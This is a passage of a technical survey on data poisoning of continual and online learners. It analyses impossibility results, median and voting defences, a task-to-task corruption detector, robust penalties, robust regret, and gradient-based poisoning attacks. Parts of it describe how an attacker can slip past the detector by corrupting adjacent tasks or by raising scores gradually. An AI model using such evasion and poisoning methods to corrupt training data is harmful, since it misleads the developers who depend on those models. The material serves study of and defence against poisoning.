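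Whether any learner can defeat the noise attack depends on the distribution of the noise. If the attacker draws it from a normal distribution, even a learner with all the data can do no better than the average, so the impossibility again applies to every learner. If the attacker instead adds $+\sqrt{M}$ or $-\sqrt{M}$ on the toss of a coin, the data form two clusters with the truth halfway between them. With 100 tasks, $M=100$ and natural noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average is typically off by about 1.0, while the midpoint of the two clusters is off by about 0.1. A learner could find that midpoint by keeping two running averages, without storing any old data. No choice of $c_t$ can do this, because the update always blends everything into one average.

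The argument also extends to attackers who corrupt only a fixed share of the tasks, provided that the defender sets the penalties in advance. An attacker who shifts the heaviest tenth of the tasks by $\Delta$ controls at least a tenth of the total weight, so the expected error is at least $\Delta/10$ in the limit. The argument does not cover a learner that sets each penalty based on the data. Such a learner could reject an implausible task by setting $H_t$ to infinity, as Hu and Duan's detection method does. Whether it can withstand corruption of a minority of tasks remains open.

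### Tolerating a corrupted minority

A learner that sees all the data at once can still learn well when a fixed fraction of tasks is corrupted. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives datasets from $N$ sources with $m$ examples each. An adversary who knows all the data and the learning algorithm replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of the datasets with arbitrary data. As long as $\alpha$ is below one half, there is a learner whose excess risk goes to zero as $m$ grows.

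The learner filters the sources before training. For each pair of datasets, it finds the largest gap between them in any one model's average loss, over all models in the class. It trusts a source if this gap is small for at least half of the other sources, then trains on the pooled data from all trusted sources. Honest sources are close to one another and form a majority, so they pass. A corrupted source passes only if it is close to at least one honest source, in which case training on it does little damage. The filter does not require the value of $\alpha$.

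Against an adversary who controls a fixed set of sources, the excess risk in common settings is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $k$ is the number of honest sources. With 100 sources, ten of them corrupted, and 1,000 examples each, this comes to about 0.0065, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner with one source that it knows to be honest gets about 0.032 by the same measure. Pooling data therefore pays even when some of the contributors are malicious.

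Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner cannot be robust if it merges the data from all the sources. For some data distributions on which a perfect classifier exists, the adversary can push the learner's error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with a probability of more than 1 in 20, no matter how large $m$ is. With a tenth of the sources corrupted, this bound is 1.4%. A continual learner also receives its data in separate batches, so it knows which batch each example came from, but it normally discards each batch before it can compare it with the others.

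Adding more sources does not help if each one stays small, because for any learner the error can exceed $\alpha/(8m)$ with the same probability however large $N$ is. In Hu and Duan's model, each task contains one example and only the number of tasks grows, so a fixed share of corrupted tasks would leave some error even if the learner stored everything. Seeing all the tasks would still help, because the remaining error would no longer depend on the size of the corruption.

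Taking the median limits the damage from a few corrupted estimates. Suppose the learner stores one estimate from each of 100 tasks, and the attacker moves ten of them far upwards. The median of all 100 is the point with 50 clean estimates below it and 40 above. For normally distributed noise, this is about 0.14 standard deviations too high, whether the attacker shifts the ten estimates by 10 standard deviations or by 10 million. A running average would be off by 1 standard deviation in the first case and by a million in the second. Natural noise adds a random error of about 0.13 standard deviations to the median. Without an attack, the median is about 25% less precise than the average, a modest loss for the protection it gives.

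The median's systematic error shrinks with more examples per task, but not with more tasks. With 100 examples per task, the noise in each estimate is ten times smaller, and so is the median's error. This matches a lower bound by Yin and colleagues, cited by Konstantinov and colleagues, under which no method of estimating a mean from several machines can avoid an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt{m}$. The median's systematic error also grows with the number of corrupted estimates, from 0.57 standard deviations with 30 to about 2.1 with 49, and with 50 or more the attacker can move the median anywhere.

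### Averaging or lack of memory?

Unlike the regularised learner, the median limits the influence of each task and stores something from every task. The first difference appears to matter more. With squared error, a corrupted task moves the estimate in proportion to the size of the corruption. With absolute error as the loss, the same regularised learner still stores nothing except its current estimate, but each update moves that estimate towards the new number by at most $1/H_t$. For $H_t=9$ that is 0.11, so ten corrupted tasks at the end of the sequence move the estimate by at most 1.1, however large the shift. With squared error they move it by 6.5 for a shift of 10, and by 651 for a shift of 1,000.

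Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the l1 loss*, prove a result of this kind for linear regression with $d$ parameters. Their learner sees each example once. It moves its parameters in a direction that depends only on whether its prediction was too high or too low, and then averages the positions it has passed through. If each output is corrupted with probability $\eta$, the main term of the squared error is of order

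$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{(1-\eta)^2\,n}$$

after $n$ examples, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural noise. The size of the corruption does not appear. Going by this term, corrupting a tenth of the outputs costs the learner about 23% more data, and corrupting half costs it four times as much.

Unlike the median, this learner eventually reaches the truth, but only because the adversary is much weaker. The adversary corrupts random examples and changes only their outputs, in a way that does not depend on the inputs. The inputs are also centred on zero, so raising an output pushes each parameter up about as often as down. In the one-parameter model the input is always 1, so every upward corruption pushes the parameter in the same direction. A learner that takes small steps of this kind would then settle near the median, with the same error of about 0.14 standard deviations. For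 an adversary who inspects the data first, Pesme and Flammarion report a best possible error of order $\sigma(\eta+\sqrt{d/n})$, which does not go to zero as $n$ grows.

Robustness in high dimensions is also possible with little memory. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a low-memory algorithm that estimates a mean in a single pass when a small constant fraction of the data is corrupted.

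Memory matters when the attacker can concentrate the corruption. Suppose the last 1,000 of 10,000 tasks are corrupt and all shifted by 10. A learner that moves by up to 0.11 per task can be pulled that far in about 90 tasks, while the median of 10,000 stored estimates is only 0.14 standard deviations off. A learner without stored data can resist by taking smaller and smaller steps. If the largest step at task $t$ is $1/t$, the last 1,000 tasks together can move it by only about 0.105, in line with Kloft and Laskov's logarithmic bound. But it then adapts very slowly to real change, as does the median of all past estimates. If the truth moves by $v$ per task, the median lags by $49.5v$ after 100 tasks, the same as the running average.

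Storing more data cannot remove this conflict. If a learner follows a genuine change after $k$ tasks, it will also follow $k$ corrupted tasks that imitate the change, because the data are the same in both cases. This applies the argument from Hu and Duan's first proof to part of a sequence.

Limiting each point's pull can be enough to contain an attack when clean data keeps arriving alongside the attacker's. In one version of their model, Kloft and Laskov let the attacker supply a random fraction $\nu$ of the points, while the clean points stay centred on the original position. The expected displacement never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, even if each new point has a fixed weight. An attacker with 5% of the traffic therefore moves the centre by at most 0.053 radii in expectation, however long the attack lasts. The attacker's pull never exceeds one radius, while the pull of the clean points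 grows with the displacement, so the two soon balance. This result assumes that the detector keeps accepting clean points. A second result gives a similar bound when the detector can reject some of them, provided that it is reset if false alarms exceed a set rate and that this rate is low.

A practical counterpart of the median is to let separately trained models vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure the attack budget in time. The attacker may corrupt any number of examples but cannot backdate them, so the attack is limited by how long ago it began and how long it lasted. The defence trains one model on each period's data and takes a majority vote of the latest $k$ models. If the attack began eight months ago and 24 monthly models vote, the 16 oldest must be clean. If the leading answer is at least eight votes ahead among those 16, the attacker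 cannot change the outcome unless a tie is broken in their favour.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models sorted into 41 categories. Each monthly model was a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. With 24 voters, the guarantee held for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy on clean data fell only slightly from the baseline, but the baseline was just 54.09%, so the guarantee protects many of the correct answers from the attacker without ensuring that most answers are correct.

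The value of old data also varied widely between categories in the experiment. For world news, a single model trained on the latest month reached 59.0% accuracy, while one trained on the latest twelve months reached only 25.6%. For travel, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%. A voting system with a long history would be safer against a long attack in both categories, but it would lose more accuracy where the news changes quickly.

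Medians and votes also require the tasks to share the same prediction problem. In class-incremental learning, a model trained only on twos and threes cannot help decide whether an image shows a zero. In this setting, losing old data causes a kind of damage that the one-parameter model cannot represent. Pawlak and colleagues applied the bait attack to the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks and compared joint with sequential training. When the network trained on all the tasks together, final accuracy on the classes of the other four tasks did not fall. When it learned them in sequence, using learning without forgetting, final accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 on the later ones, compared with a clean run. The corrupted images were the same in both cases, but in joint training the network also saw clean images of the other classes alongside them.

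## Defences with proved error rates

Hu and Duan propose a defence for each of the two types of attack that their impossibility proofs don't cover. Against an attacker who corrupts only a few tasks, but by any amount, the learner detects and discards suspicious tasks. Against an attacker who adds a limited amount of zero-mean noise to every task, the learner adjusts its regulariser. They prove upper bounds on the final error for both defences in linear regression. The numerical examples below that use one or two parameters are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

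### Why a large jump is ambiguous

An unusually large change in the parameters can signal that the new task is corrupted, but it can also occur when a clean task repairs earlier damage. With a fixed penalty of $H=9$, the one-parameter learner moves a tenth of the way towards each new number. Suppose the true value is 0. If the estimate is 0 and an attacker supplies the number 50, the estimate moves by 5. If earlier attacks have pushed the estimate to 50 and a clean task supplies 0, it also moves by 5, so a rule that rejects moves this large would block the repair too.

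Hu and Duan's solution, task-to-task verification, combines the last two updates. Both depend on the older parameters $w_{t-2}$, which contain whatever damage earlier attacks left behind. The detection score multiplies each update by a matrix and subtracts:

$$d_t=\left\lVert D^1_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})-D^2_t\,(w_{t-1}-w_{t-2})\right\rVert$$

The learner computes the two matrices from its penalties and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on each task. These matrices make the contributions of $w_{t-2}$ cancel, so the score depends only on tasks $t-1$ and $t$.

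With one parameter, the multipliers are $1/(1-c_t)$ and $c_{t-1}/(1-c_{t-1})$, and substituting the update rule gives

$$d_t=\left|(y_t+\eta_t)-(y_{t-1}+\eta_{t-1})\right|$$

So the score is the difference between the numbers that the last two tasks supplied. Suppose the estimate is 50 and two clean tasks both supply 0. The estimate moves by −5 and then by −4.5. The score multiplies the newer move by 10 and the older one by 9, so it is $|10(-4.5)-9(-5)|=0$, even though both moves were large. If the estimate is 0 and the tasks supply 0 and then 50, the score is 50.

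With many parameters, the score compares the two tasks only in directions about which both contain data.

### Threshold, rollback and storage

Natural noise also makes consecutive tasks differ, so the learner needs a threshold. Hu and Duan set it so that, in a sequence without attacks, the probability of even one false alarm is at most a chosen $\epsilon$. With one parameter and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the threshold is

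$$\theta=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\epsilon}}$$

This formula uses only the variance of the noise, so it holds for any distribution, but the threshold is very high. For 100 tasks, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\sigma=1$, it is 63, so a corruption of 50 standard deviations would usually go undetected. For 10,000 tasks it is 632. If the noise is normally distributed, thresholds of about 4.9 and 6.5 would limit false alarms equally well. Hu and Duan prove a lower threshold of this type for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

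The learner cannot tell from a high score which of the two tasks is corrupt, so it discards both and restores $w_{t-2}$ and its penalty matrix. Ten isolated attacks in a sequence of 100 tasks therefore make it discard 20 tasks, ten of them clean.

The method stores two sets of parameters, their two penalty matrices and one curvature matrix, which takes $3p^2+2p$ numbers for a model with $p$ parameters. This total does not depend on the number of tasks, but it grows roughly with the square of $p$. A linear classifier with 768 inputs and 100 classes has 76,800 weights, so the full matrices would take about 18 billion numbers. Keeping only their diagonals reduces the total to 384,000.

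### What the bound guarantees

Hu and Duan combine this detector with a version of EWC that, in the one-parameter model, is almost exactly the running average. Their Theorem 4.4 bounds the expected squared error of the final parameters after $K$ corrupted tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert w_T-w^*\rVert^2\right]=O\!\left(\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}\right)$$

The one-parameter model shows where this bound comes from. A corruption that escapes detection can be at most of order $\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$. The running average gives each task a weight of $1/T$, so one such corruption moves the final estimate by at most about $1/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$. If $K$ corruptions all push in the same direction, they move it by at most about $K/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$, and squaring this gives the bound.

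The table shows the bound for $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\sigma=1$, ignoring constants. The last row is the squared error that noise alone causes in a running average of clean data.

| Corrupted tasks | $T=100$ | $T=10{,}000$ | $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| None, noise only | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

With ten corrupted tasks out of 100, the ratio in Hu and Duan's tests, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Keeping the same guarantee against ten times as many attacks requires 100 times as many tasks. The bound goes to zero only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, and if $K$ equals $\sqrt{T}$ it stays at $1/\epsilon$, or 20. With the lower threshold for well-behaved noise, undetected corruptions are so small that the error still goes to zero when $K$ grows almost as fast as $T$, for example as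 $T^{0.9}$.

The theorem also requires every direction to have data in a fixed share of the tasks. Without that condition, the error would not vanish even on clean data.

### Corrupted tasks in a row

The proof bounds the corruption in each task separately, assuming that the next task is clean. If two adjacent tasks are both corrupted, the corruption can go undetected because the score measures only the difference between them.

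Suppose an attacker shifts tasks 50, 51 and 52 by the same large amount $\Delta$. At task 50 the score is about $\Delta$, so the learner discards tasks 49 and 50. It no longer has the older model it needs to score task 51, so it accepts that task unchecked. Task 52 has the same shift as task 51, so it passes the check. Task 53 is clean and differs from task 52 by about $\Delta$, so the learner discards both and returns to the model it had after task 51, which makes the effect of that corrupt task permanent.

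The final estimate is off by about $\Delta/T$. If $\Delta=T$, the error stays at about 1 as the sequence grows, even though $K$ is only 3 and the bound in Theorem 4.4 goes to zero. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition, such as no two corrupted tasks being adjacent. At the end of a sequence, two corrupted tasks are enough to cause this error, even if their shifts differ, because the learner discards the first and accepts the second without checking it.

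The attack works because it looks like the start of a permanent shift in the truth, and the learner would also accept a real shift after discarding two tasks. Hu and Duan assume that the truth never changes, so in their setting the learner could use a stricter rule that also compares each task with a long-term average.

The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot foresee the next task's inputs. An attacker who had already seen them could put the corruption in directions that the neighbouring tasks do not measure, which the score ignores.

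### Testing the detector

Hu and Duan tested the detector on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. They shuffled the 50,000 training images of each dataset and split them into 100 tasks of 500 images, so each task is a random sample of the same data and contains nearly all the classes. These tests measure resistance to corruption but involve almost no forgetting.

For CIFAR-100, a vision transformer (a large image model) turned each image into 768 numbers, and only a linear classifier on top of it kept learning. The CIFAR-10 model was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The attacker corrupted ten tasks chosen at random. On CIFAR-100, the attack added 10 to all 768 numbers for every image in a corrupted task. The squared size of this corruption is 38.4 million per task.

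The detector found all the attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, EWC with the detector stayed close to the accuracy of an attack-free run, while plain EWC learned more slowly. The replay method iCaRL also learned more slowly, though it did better than plain EWC. The attacks on CIFAR-100 were hard to detect from accuracy alone, but the detection score showed clear peaks.

The theorem covers only corrupted labels, but the attacker in the tests changed the inputs. The CIFAR-10 detector also replaced the proved threshold with a rule that flagged any score above 2.5 times the average of the previous five available scores. An attacker who corrupted several tasks in a row could raise the score by about 40% each time without being flagged. The tests did not include an attacker who tried to avoid detection, and when ten of 100 tasks are corrupted at random, the chance that any three in a row are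 corrupted is at most about 7%.

Pawlak and colleagues also detect corrupted tasks from changes in the parameters, using what they call task vectors, but without a proved error rate.

### A penalty for the worst-case noise

If the attacker corrupts every task, discarding suspicious tasks could leave nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan's other defence keeps all the data but slows learning wherever noise would do the most harm.

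They compare it with a regulariser from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, which resembles EWC:

$$n_t\,H_t=\sum_{s<t}X_s^\top X_s+\frac{\sigma^2}{W}\,I$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of examples in the task and $W$ is an upper bound on the squared size of the true parameters. The sum measures how much data earlier tasks contained about each direction, so the penalty is stronger in directions with more data. Zhao and colleagues prove that, without an attack, this learner's error is of the same order as that of a learner with all the data at once. They also show that a penalty of equal strength in every direction can be arbitrarily worse. Their example has two tasks and two parameters, and each task contains much more data about one parameter than about the other.

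Both papers assume that the tasks' matrices $X_t^\top X_t$ commute, which means that all tasks share one set of basic directions. The regression then splits into separate one-parameter problems, one for each direction $j$. Let $g_j$ be the amount of data a task contains about direction $j$ (the sum of the squared inputs along it), and let $m_j$ be the noise variance that the attacker spends there. The expected squared error in that direction changes as follows:

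$$R_j^{t}=c_j^2\,R_j^{t-1}+(1-c_j)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2+m_j}{g_j},\qquad \sum_j m_j\le M$$

Each unit of the attack budget adds $(1-c_j)^2/g_j$ to the error, so the attacker does the most damage by putting the whole budget into the direction where this value is largest. The EWC-like learner moves by about the same fraction in every direction, so it is most sensitive in the direction with the least data.

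The defender responds by raising the penalty there. Suppose there are two directions, one with $g=100$ and one with $g=1$, and the learner has already trained on nine clean tasks. The natural noise has variance 1, and the attacker has a budget of $M=10$ for task 10. Before task 10, the squared error in the direction with little data ($g=1$) is 0.111. The table shows the error in that direction after task 10.

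| Learner | Movement towards the new data | With the attack | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC-like penalty | 10% | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Robust penalty | 1% | 0.110 | 0.109 |

The robust penalty prevents almost all the damage, but the learner also gains almost nothing from the task if it is clean. At this setting, the two directions are equally sensitive. If the attacker's budget were larger, the defender would raise both penalties together, keeping the sensitivities equal. Hu and Duan call the directions with raised penalties the protected set. To compute the penalties, the defender must know the attacker's budget, the noise level and $W$.

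### Does the robust penalty improve the long-run error?

Hu and Duan's Theorem 5.3 compares upper bounds for the two learners. Once the data in every direction outweigh the constant $\sigma^2/W$, the bound for the EWC-like learner is approximately

$$\max_j\frac{M}{T g_j}+\sum_j\frac{\sigma^2}{T g_j}$$

If the robust learner protects the first $q$ directions, its bound is approximately

$$\frac{M+q\sigma^2}{T\left(\sum_{j\le q}f_j\sqrt{g_j}\right)^2}+\sum_{j>q}\frac{\sigma^2}{T g_j}$$

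where $f_j$ is direction $j$'s share of the total error in the protected set. Both bounds fall as $1/T$, so any advantage is a constant factor.

With $T=1{,}000$, $M=100$, $\sigma^2=1$, nine directions at $g=100$ and one at $g=1$, the attack term for the EWC-like learner is 0.1. If the tenth direction also had $g=100$, the term would be 0.001, so a single direction with little data makes the bound about 100 times worse. If the robust learner's protected set contains the direction with little data and one other, with equal shares of the error, the first term of its bound is only 0.0034.

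This comparison is misleading because no regulariser can achieve such a low error in the long run. In every task, an attacker can spend the whole budget on the direction with little data. The argument from the second impossibility proof then applies to that direction alone. The learner's weights in that direction must add up to nearly 1, so the noise leaves a squared error of at least about $(M+\sigma^2)/(Tg_j)$, or 0.101 in the example. The EWC-like learner reaches this limit.

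There is no contradiction because the theorem covers only a stationary case, in which the protected set and the shares $f_j$ converge to fixed values. Hu and Duan's formulas imply that, under the worst-case split of the attack budget, the error in each protected direction shrinks by the factor $c_j$ at every task. The error shrinks faster in directions with more data, so those directions' share of it falls until they leave the protected set. The shares can stay fixed only if all the protected directions have the same amount of data, and then the two bounds are equal. So the theorem does not show that the EWC-like learner is worse in the long run.

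The robust penalty can still help in short sequences, or after a clean start as in the example with ten tasks. Early on, the EWC-like learner trusts new data too much because its penalty takes no account of the attack. The most vulnerable direction at that stage is not always the one with the least data. If a direction has total data $S$ over the whole sequence, the attack can add up to

$$\frac{M S}{(\sigma^2/W+S)^2}$$

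to the error. With $M=10$ and $\sigma^2=W=1$, this is 2.5 for $S=1$ but only about 0.1 for $S=100$ or $S=0.01$. When there is almost no data about a direction, the learner barely moves along it, so the attacker can do little there.

Hu and Duan's synthetic test falls in this early phase. It has ten tasks of 20 examples each, eight parameters and a budget of $M=10$. The amount of data differs by a factor of up to 10,000 between directions, and the directions vary from task to task, so the matrices do not commute. The robust learner's error, averaged over 500 simulated attacks, fell faster than the EWC-like learner's.

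They also tested the defence on the CIFAR-100 tasks with the frozen transformer. The attacker corrupted every task with a budget of $M=2{,}000$, or 4 per image, compared with 76,800 per image in the test of the detector. The robust regulariser sped up learning and reduced the loss of accuracy compared with EWC, while iCaRL did much worse than either. Again the attacker changed the inputs, and the theorem does not cover such attacks.

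### What other guarantees exist

A learner that sees all the tasks at once shows how much better detection could be. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study tasks that may have different true parameters, with an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\alpha$ of them. They prove that several common methods, including scoring each task and removing outliers, can suffer an error of order

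$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

for $d$ parameters and $n$ examples per task, whereas the lower bound for any method is of order $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. With a tenth of the tasks corrupted, $d=768$ and $n=500$, these come to about 0.124 and 0.0045.

The gap arises because the noise in a task's estimate has a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a shift of that length in a corrupted task doesn't stand out. The noise points in different directions across tasks and mostly cancels, but the shifts in corrupted tasks can all point in the same direction. Hu and Duan's score is also a length, and its threshold grows with the number of parameters, so it probably has the same weakness.

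Tian and colleagues nearly close the gap with a filtering algorithm that compares the gradients of all the tasks at every training step and looks for directions in which they vary too much. A continual learner cannot do this directly because it no longer has the earlier tasks' data.

*Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees against outlier tasks require a minimum amount of data in every direction, which is often unrealistic when there are many parameters.

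The guarantee that Wang and Feizi prove for their voting defence holds for any type of model, not only linear ones. A developer can also apply it after a suspected attack, using the votes on a single prediction to calculate the shortest attack that could have changed that prediction. The guarantee weakens if each model trains on several periods of data. For example, if a new model is trained each month on three months of data, a six-month attack can affect eight models instead of six.

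In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) compute upper bounds on the damage from an attacker who watches an online learner and adapts to it. So far they can do this efficiently only for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

A developer may also discover a corrupted task long after training on it. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) adapts certified unlearning to continual learning, with the aim of publishing a model that is statistically almost indistinguishable from one never trained on the deleted task. The simplest method relies on forgetting to reduce the task's influence and adds enough random noise to hide what remains, without otherwise changing the parameters. A more precise method stores each task's update and an approximation of its Hessian, uses them to estimate how later training transformed the unwanted update, and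 corrects the parameters accordingly.

Both methods were tested on CIFAR-100, divided into 30 tasks with different mixes of data. Before noise was added, relying on forgetting left the parameters 0.0835 away from those of a fully retrained model, while the correction based on a diagonal Hessian left them 0.0094 away. The correction took 284 seconds, compared with 951 for full retraining. Its storage grows with the number of tasks. Discarding older records limits this growth but raises the error to 0.0451.

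The experiments deleted ordinary tasks, and the method may work less well on heavily corrupted ones. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much any one example can affect the parameters, and the correction is most accurate when the deleted task changed the model only a little. Deletion also conflicts with the main goal of continual learning because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a learner that retains old tasks better also retains more of whatever the developer later wants to remove.

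## Online learners under corruption and under attackers who respond

Hu and Duan's detector rolls back suspicious tasks, which suits a learner that receives its data in large batches. An online learner updates after every example or small batch, and people often rely on its predictions while it is still learning, so theorists judge it by its regret.

Ordinary regret is of little use under corruption, because the loss in a single corrupted round can be arbitrarily large. Van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, therefore introduced robust regret. If $S$ is the set of uncorrupted rounds and $u$ is a fixed choice of parameters, it is

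$$R_T(u,S)=\sum_{t\in S}\left(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)\right)$$

The learner does not know $S$, only that at most $K$ of the $T$ rounds lie outside it. Corrupted rounds still matter because they change the parameters the learner uses in later clean rounds. Many popular methods are especially fragile because they set their step size from the gradients seen so far, so one enormous gradient leaves them with tiny steps for the rest of the sequence.

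### Filtering the largest gradients

Van Erven and colleagues put a filter in front of an ordinary online algorithm. The filter keeps a list of the $K+1$ longest gradients up to and including the current round. If the current gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest on the list, the learner skips the round.

Suppose $K=2$, clean gradients have length at most 1, and the list contains 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The attacker sends a gradient of length 1,000. The list becomes 1,000, 1 and 0.9, so the threshold is 1.8 and the learner skips the round. After a second attack, the list is 1,000, 1,000 and 1, and the threshold is 2. The attacker has now used up the budget, so the list always contains at least one clean gradient and the threshold cannot exceed 2.

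If $G$ is the length of the longest clean gradient, the filter accepts no gradient longer than $2G$, which limits the harm from each corrupted round. The filter can also skip clean rounds, especially early on. But it adds the skipped gradients to the list too, so the threshold at least doubles with every $K+1$ skips. The lengths of the skipped clean gradients therefore add up to at most $2(K+1)G$, however long the sequence is.

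With online gradient descent as the underlying algorithm, robust regret is at most

$$2DG\left(\sqrt{T}+2K+\sqrt{K}+2\right)$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two permitted parameter settings. The size of the corruption does not appear. The table shows this bound divided by the number of rounds, for $D=G=1$.

| Corrupted rounds | $T=10{,}000$ | $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
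| 10 | 0.025 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.0024 |
| A tenth of all rounds | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Up to about $\sqrt{T}$ corrupted rounds leave the growth rate of the regret unchanged. If the losses curve upwards in every direction, as squared error often does, regret on clean data grows only as $\log T$, so corruption starts to dominate after about $\log T$ corrupted rounds.

### Why the cost must grow with the number of corrupted rounds

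No online learner can avoid regret proportional to $K$. Van Erven and colleagues prove this with a game in which the learner chooses a number $w$ between −1 and 1 in each round, and a coin toss then decides whether the loss is $w$ or $-w$. The learner cannot predict the toss, so its expected loss is zero whatever $w$ it chooses.

The adversary picks heads or tails at random and declares corrupted every round among the first $K$ that had the other result. About $K/2$ of these rounds remain, all with the same result, and a fixed choice of −1 or 1 would have gained 1 in each of them. In later rounds, the learner and the fixed choice both gain zero on average. The expected robust regret is therefore $K/2$, or $DGK/4$ in general.

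As in Hu and Duan's first proof, corrupted and clean data look alike, so extra memory would not help. Average regret per round can be guaranteed to go to zero only if $K$ grows more slowly than $T$, which rules out an adversary who corrupts a fixed share of the rounds. A similar construction gives a regret term proportional to $K$ for losses that curve upwards in every direction.

### When a fixed share of outliers is tolerable

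Van Erven and colleagues can allow a fixed share of outliers if they add two assumptions. The gradients must be independent draws from one distribution, and the outliers must be exactly those above a certain quantile of length, such as the longest tenth. The learner estimates the quantile from past gradients and uses a round only if its gradient is almost certainly below it. If a share $p$ of the gradients are clean and $G_p$ is the quantile, the filter adds at most

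$$DG_p\left(4\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,T\ln T}+\tfrac{13}{3}(\ln T)^2+3\right)$$

to the regret that the underlying algorithm would have on the clean rounds alone. With $p=0.9$, a million rounds and $D=G_p=1$, this is about 0.007 per round, compared with roughly 0.40 for an adversary who corrupts any tenth of the rounds.

The adversary in the coin-toss proof could declare ordinary rounds corrupted after the fact. Here, length alone determines which rounds count as corrupted, so the guarantee suits faulty sensors and data with occasional extreme values but is less useful against poisoning. One version lets an adversary choose the labels, provided that the inputs are independent draws, and treats unusually long inputs as the outliers. But a false label on an input of normal length then counts as clean data, and the learner's regret is measured against the best fixed choice for those false labels.

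### Parameters without a fixed limit

The bounds so far require the parameters to stay within a region of diameter $D$, but most models have no such limit. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) test an algorithm whose parameters can grow exponentially, which lets it reach a distant optimum quickly. The loss was the parameter's distance from 1. When they reversed the sign of the gradient in 20 of 400 rounds, the parameter moved exponentially far from 1. A filter for large gradients would have missed this attack, because the reversed gradients were the same size as the originals.

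Their own method assumes a known limit $G$ on the length of the true gradients and shortens any longer gradient to $G$. A corrupted round can then mislead the learner by an amount of order $G$ times the size of its parameters. Over $K$ rounds, the harm is at most of order $KG$ times the largest size the parameters reach. The method also adds a penalty on large parameters, designed so that its total over the sequence is at least as large as this harm. For any fixed comparison point $u$, however, the penalty adds up to only about $KG\lVert u\rVert$. The final regret, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

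$$\lVert u\rVert\,G\left(\sqrt{T}+K\right)$$

and they prove a matching lower bound. Unlike robust regret, this regret includes the corrupted rounds, measured by their true losses. $K$ can either count the corrupted rounds or measure the total size of the corruption in units of $G$, so the result also covers small changes in every round.

The penalty pulls the parameters towards zero, rather than holding them near their previous values as a continual learner's regulariser does. Because of this pull, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the all-zero setting by at most a constant, however many rounds the attacker corrupts. This is a useful safeguard if zero represents a safe default action. If $G$ is unknown, the regret increases by a further term of order $(\lVert u\rVert^2+G^2)K$, and whether the factor $K$ is necessary remains an open question.

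### Why low regret does not prevent forgetting

Regret includes the loss of each $w_t$ only on round $t$, so a learner can sometimes lower its regret by forgetting. For example, suppose the one-parameter learner's loss is half the squared error, and the correct number is 0 for the first 5,000 rounds and 1 for the next 5,000.

A learner that copies the latest number makes a single mistake, when the number changes, and its total loss is 0.5. The best fixed choice is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.125 per round, or 1,250 in total. The copying learner's regret is therefore about −1,250, although it retains nothing from the first half. A running average ends at 0.5, but its total loss is also about 1,250, so its regret is about zero. The copying learner therefore has much lower regret, even though the running average has lower excess risk over both tasks.

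Robust regret also does not capture the damage from an attacker who corrupts the last rounds before deployment, because no clean rounds follow in which that damage could add to the regret.

Low robust regret protects the model if all the clean examples come from one distribution, as they do in a well-shuffled stream but not in a sequence of different tasks. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the average of the learner's parameters over all rounds has an expected excess risk of at most the expected robust regret divided by the expected number of clean rounds. When each example is corrupted with probability $\epsilon$, an error of order $DG\epsilon$ remains however long training continues.

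### Harming the final model or every model

An attacker who knows how the learner updates can choose which examples to corrupt and how. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied an attacker who knows the algorithm and the whole stream in advance, including the order of the examples. The attacker may replace at most $K$ examples, and the replacements must lie inside a fixed range because enormous inputs would otherwise make attacks trivial.

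They distinguish two goals, with $f(w)$ as the harm done by a model with parameters $w$, such as its error rate:

$$\max f(w_T)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(w_t)$$

The semi-online setting applies when someone trains a classifier on a stream and deploys only the final version. The fully online setting applies when people use every intermediate version, as with a tool that predicts share prices while it learns.

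A changed example affects the next set of parameters and, through them, all later ones. Wang and Chaudhuri use the chain rule to trace this effect backwards through the stream, then adjust the chosen examples step by step to increase the harm. Because trying every set of $K$ positions would take far too long, they compare three shortcuts: repeatedly altering the most influential example, altering the best run of consecutive examples, and altering a group at the start and then others at regular intervals.

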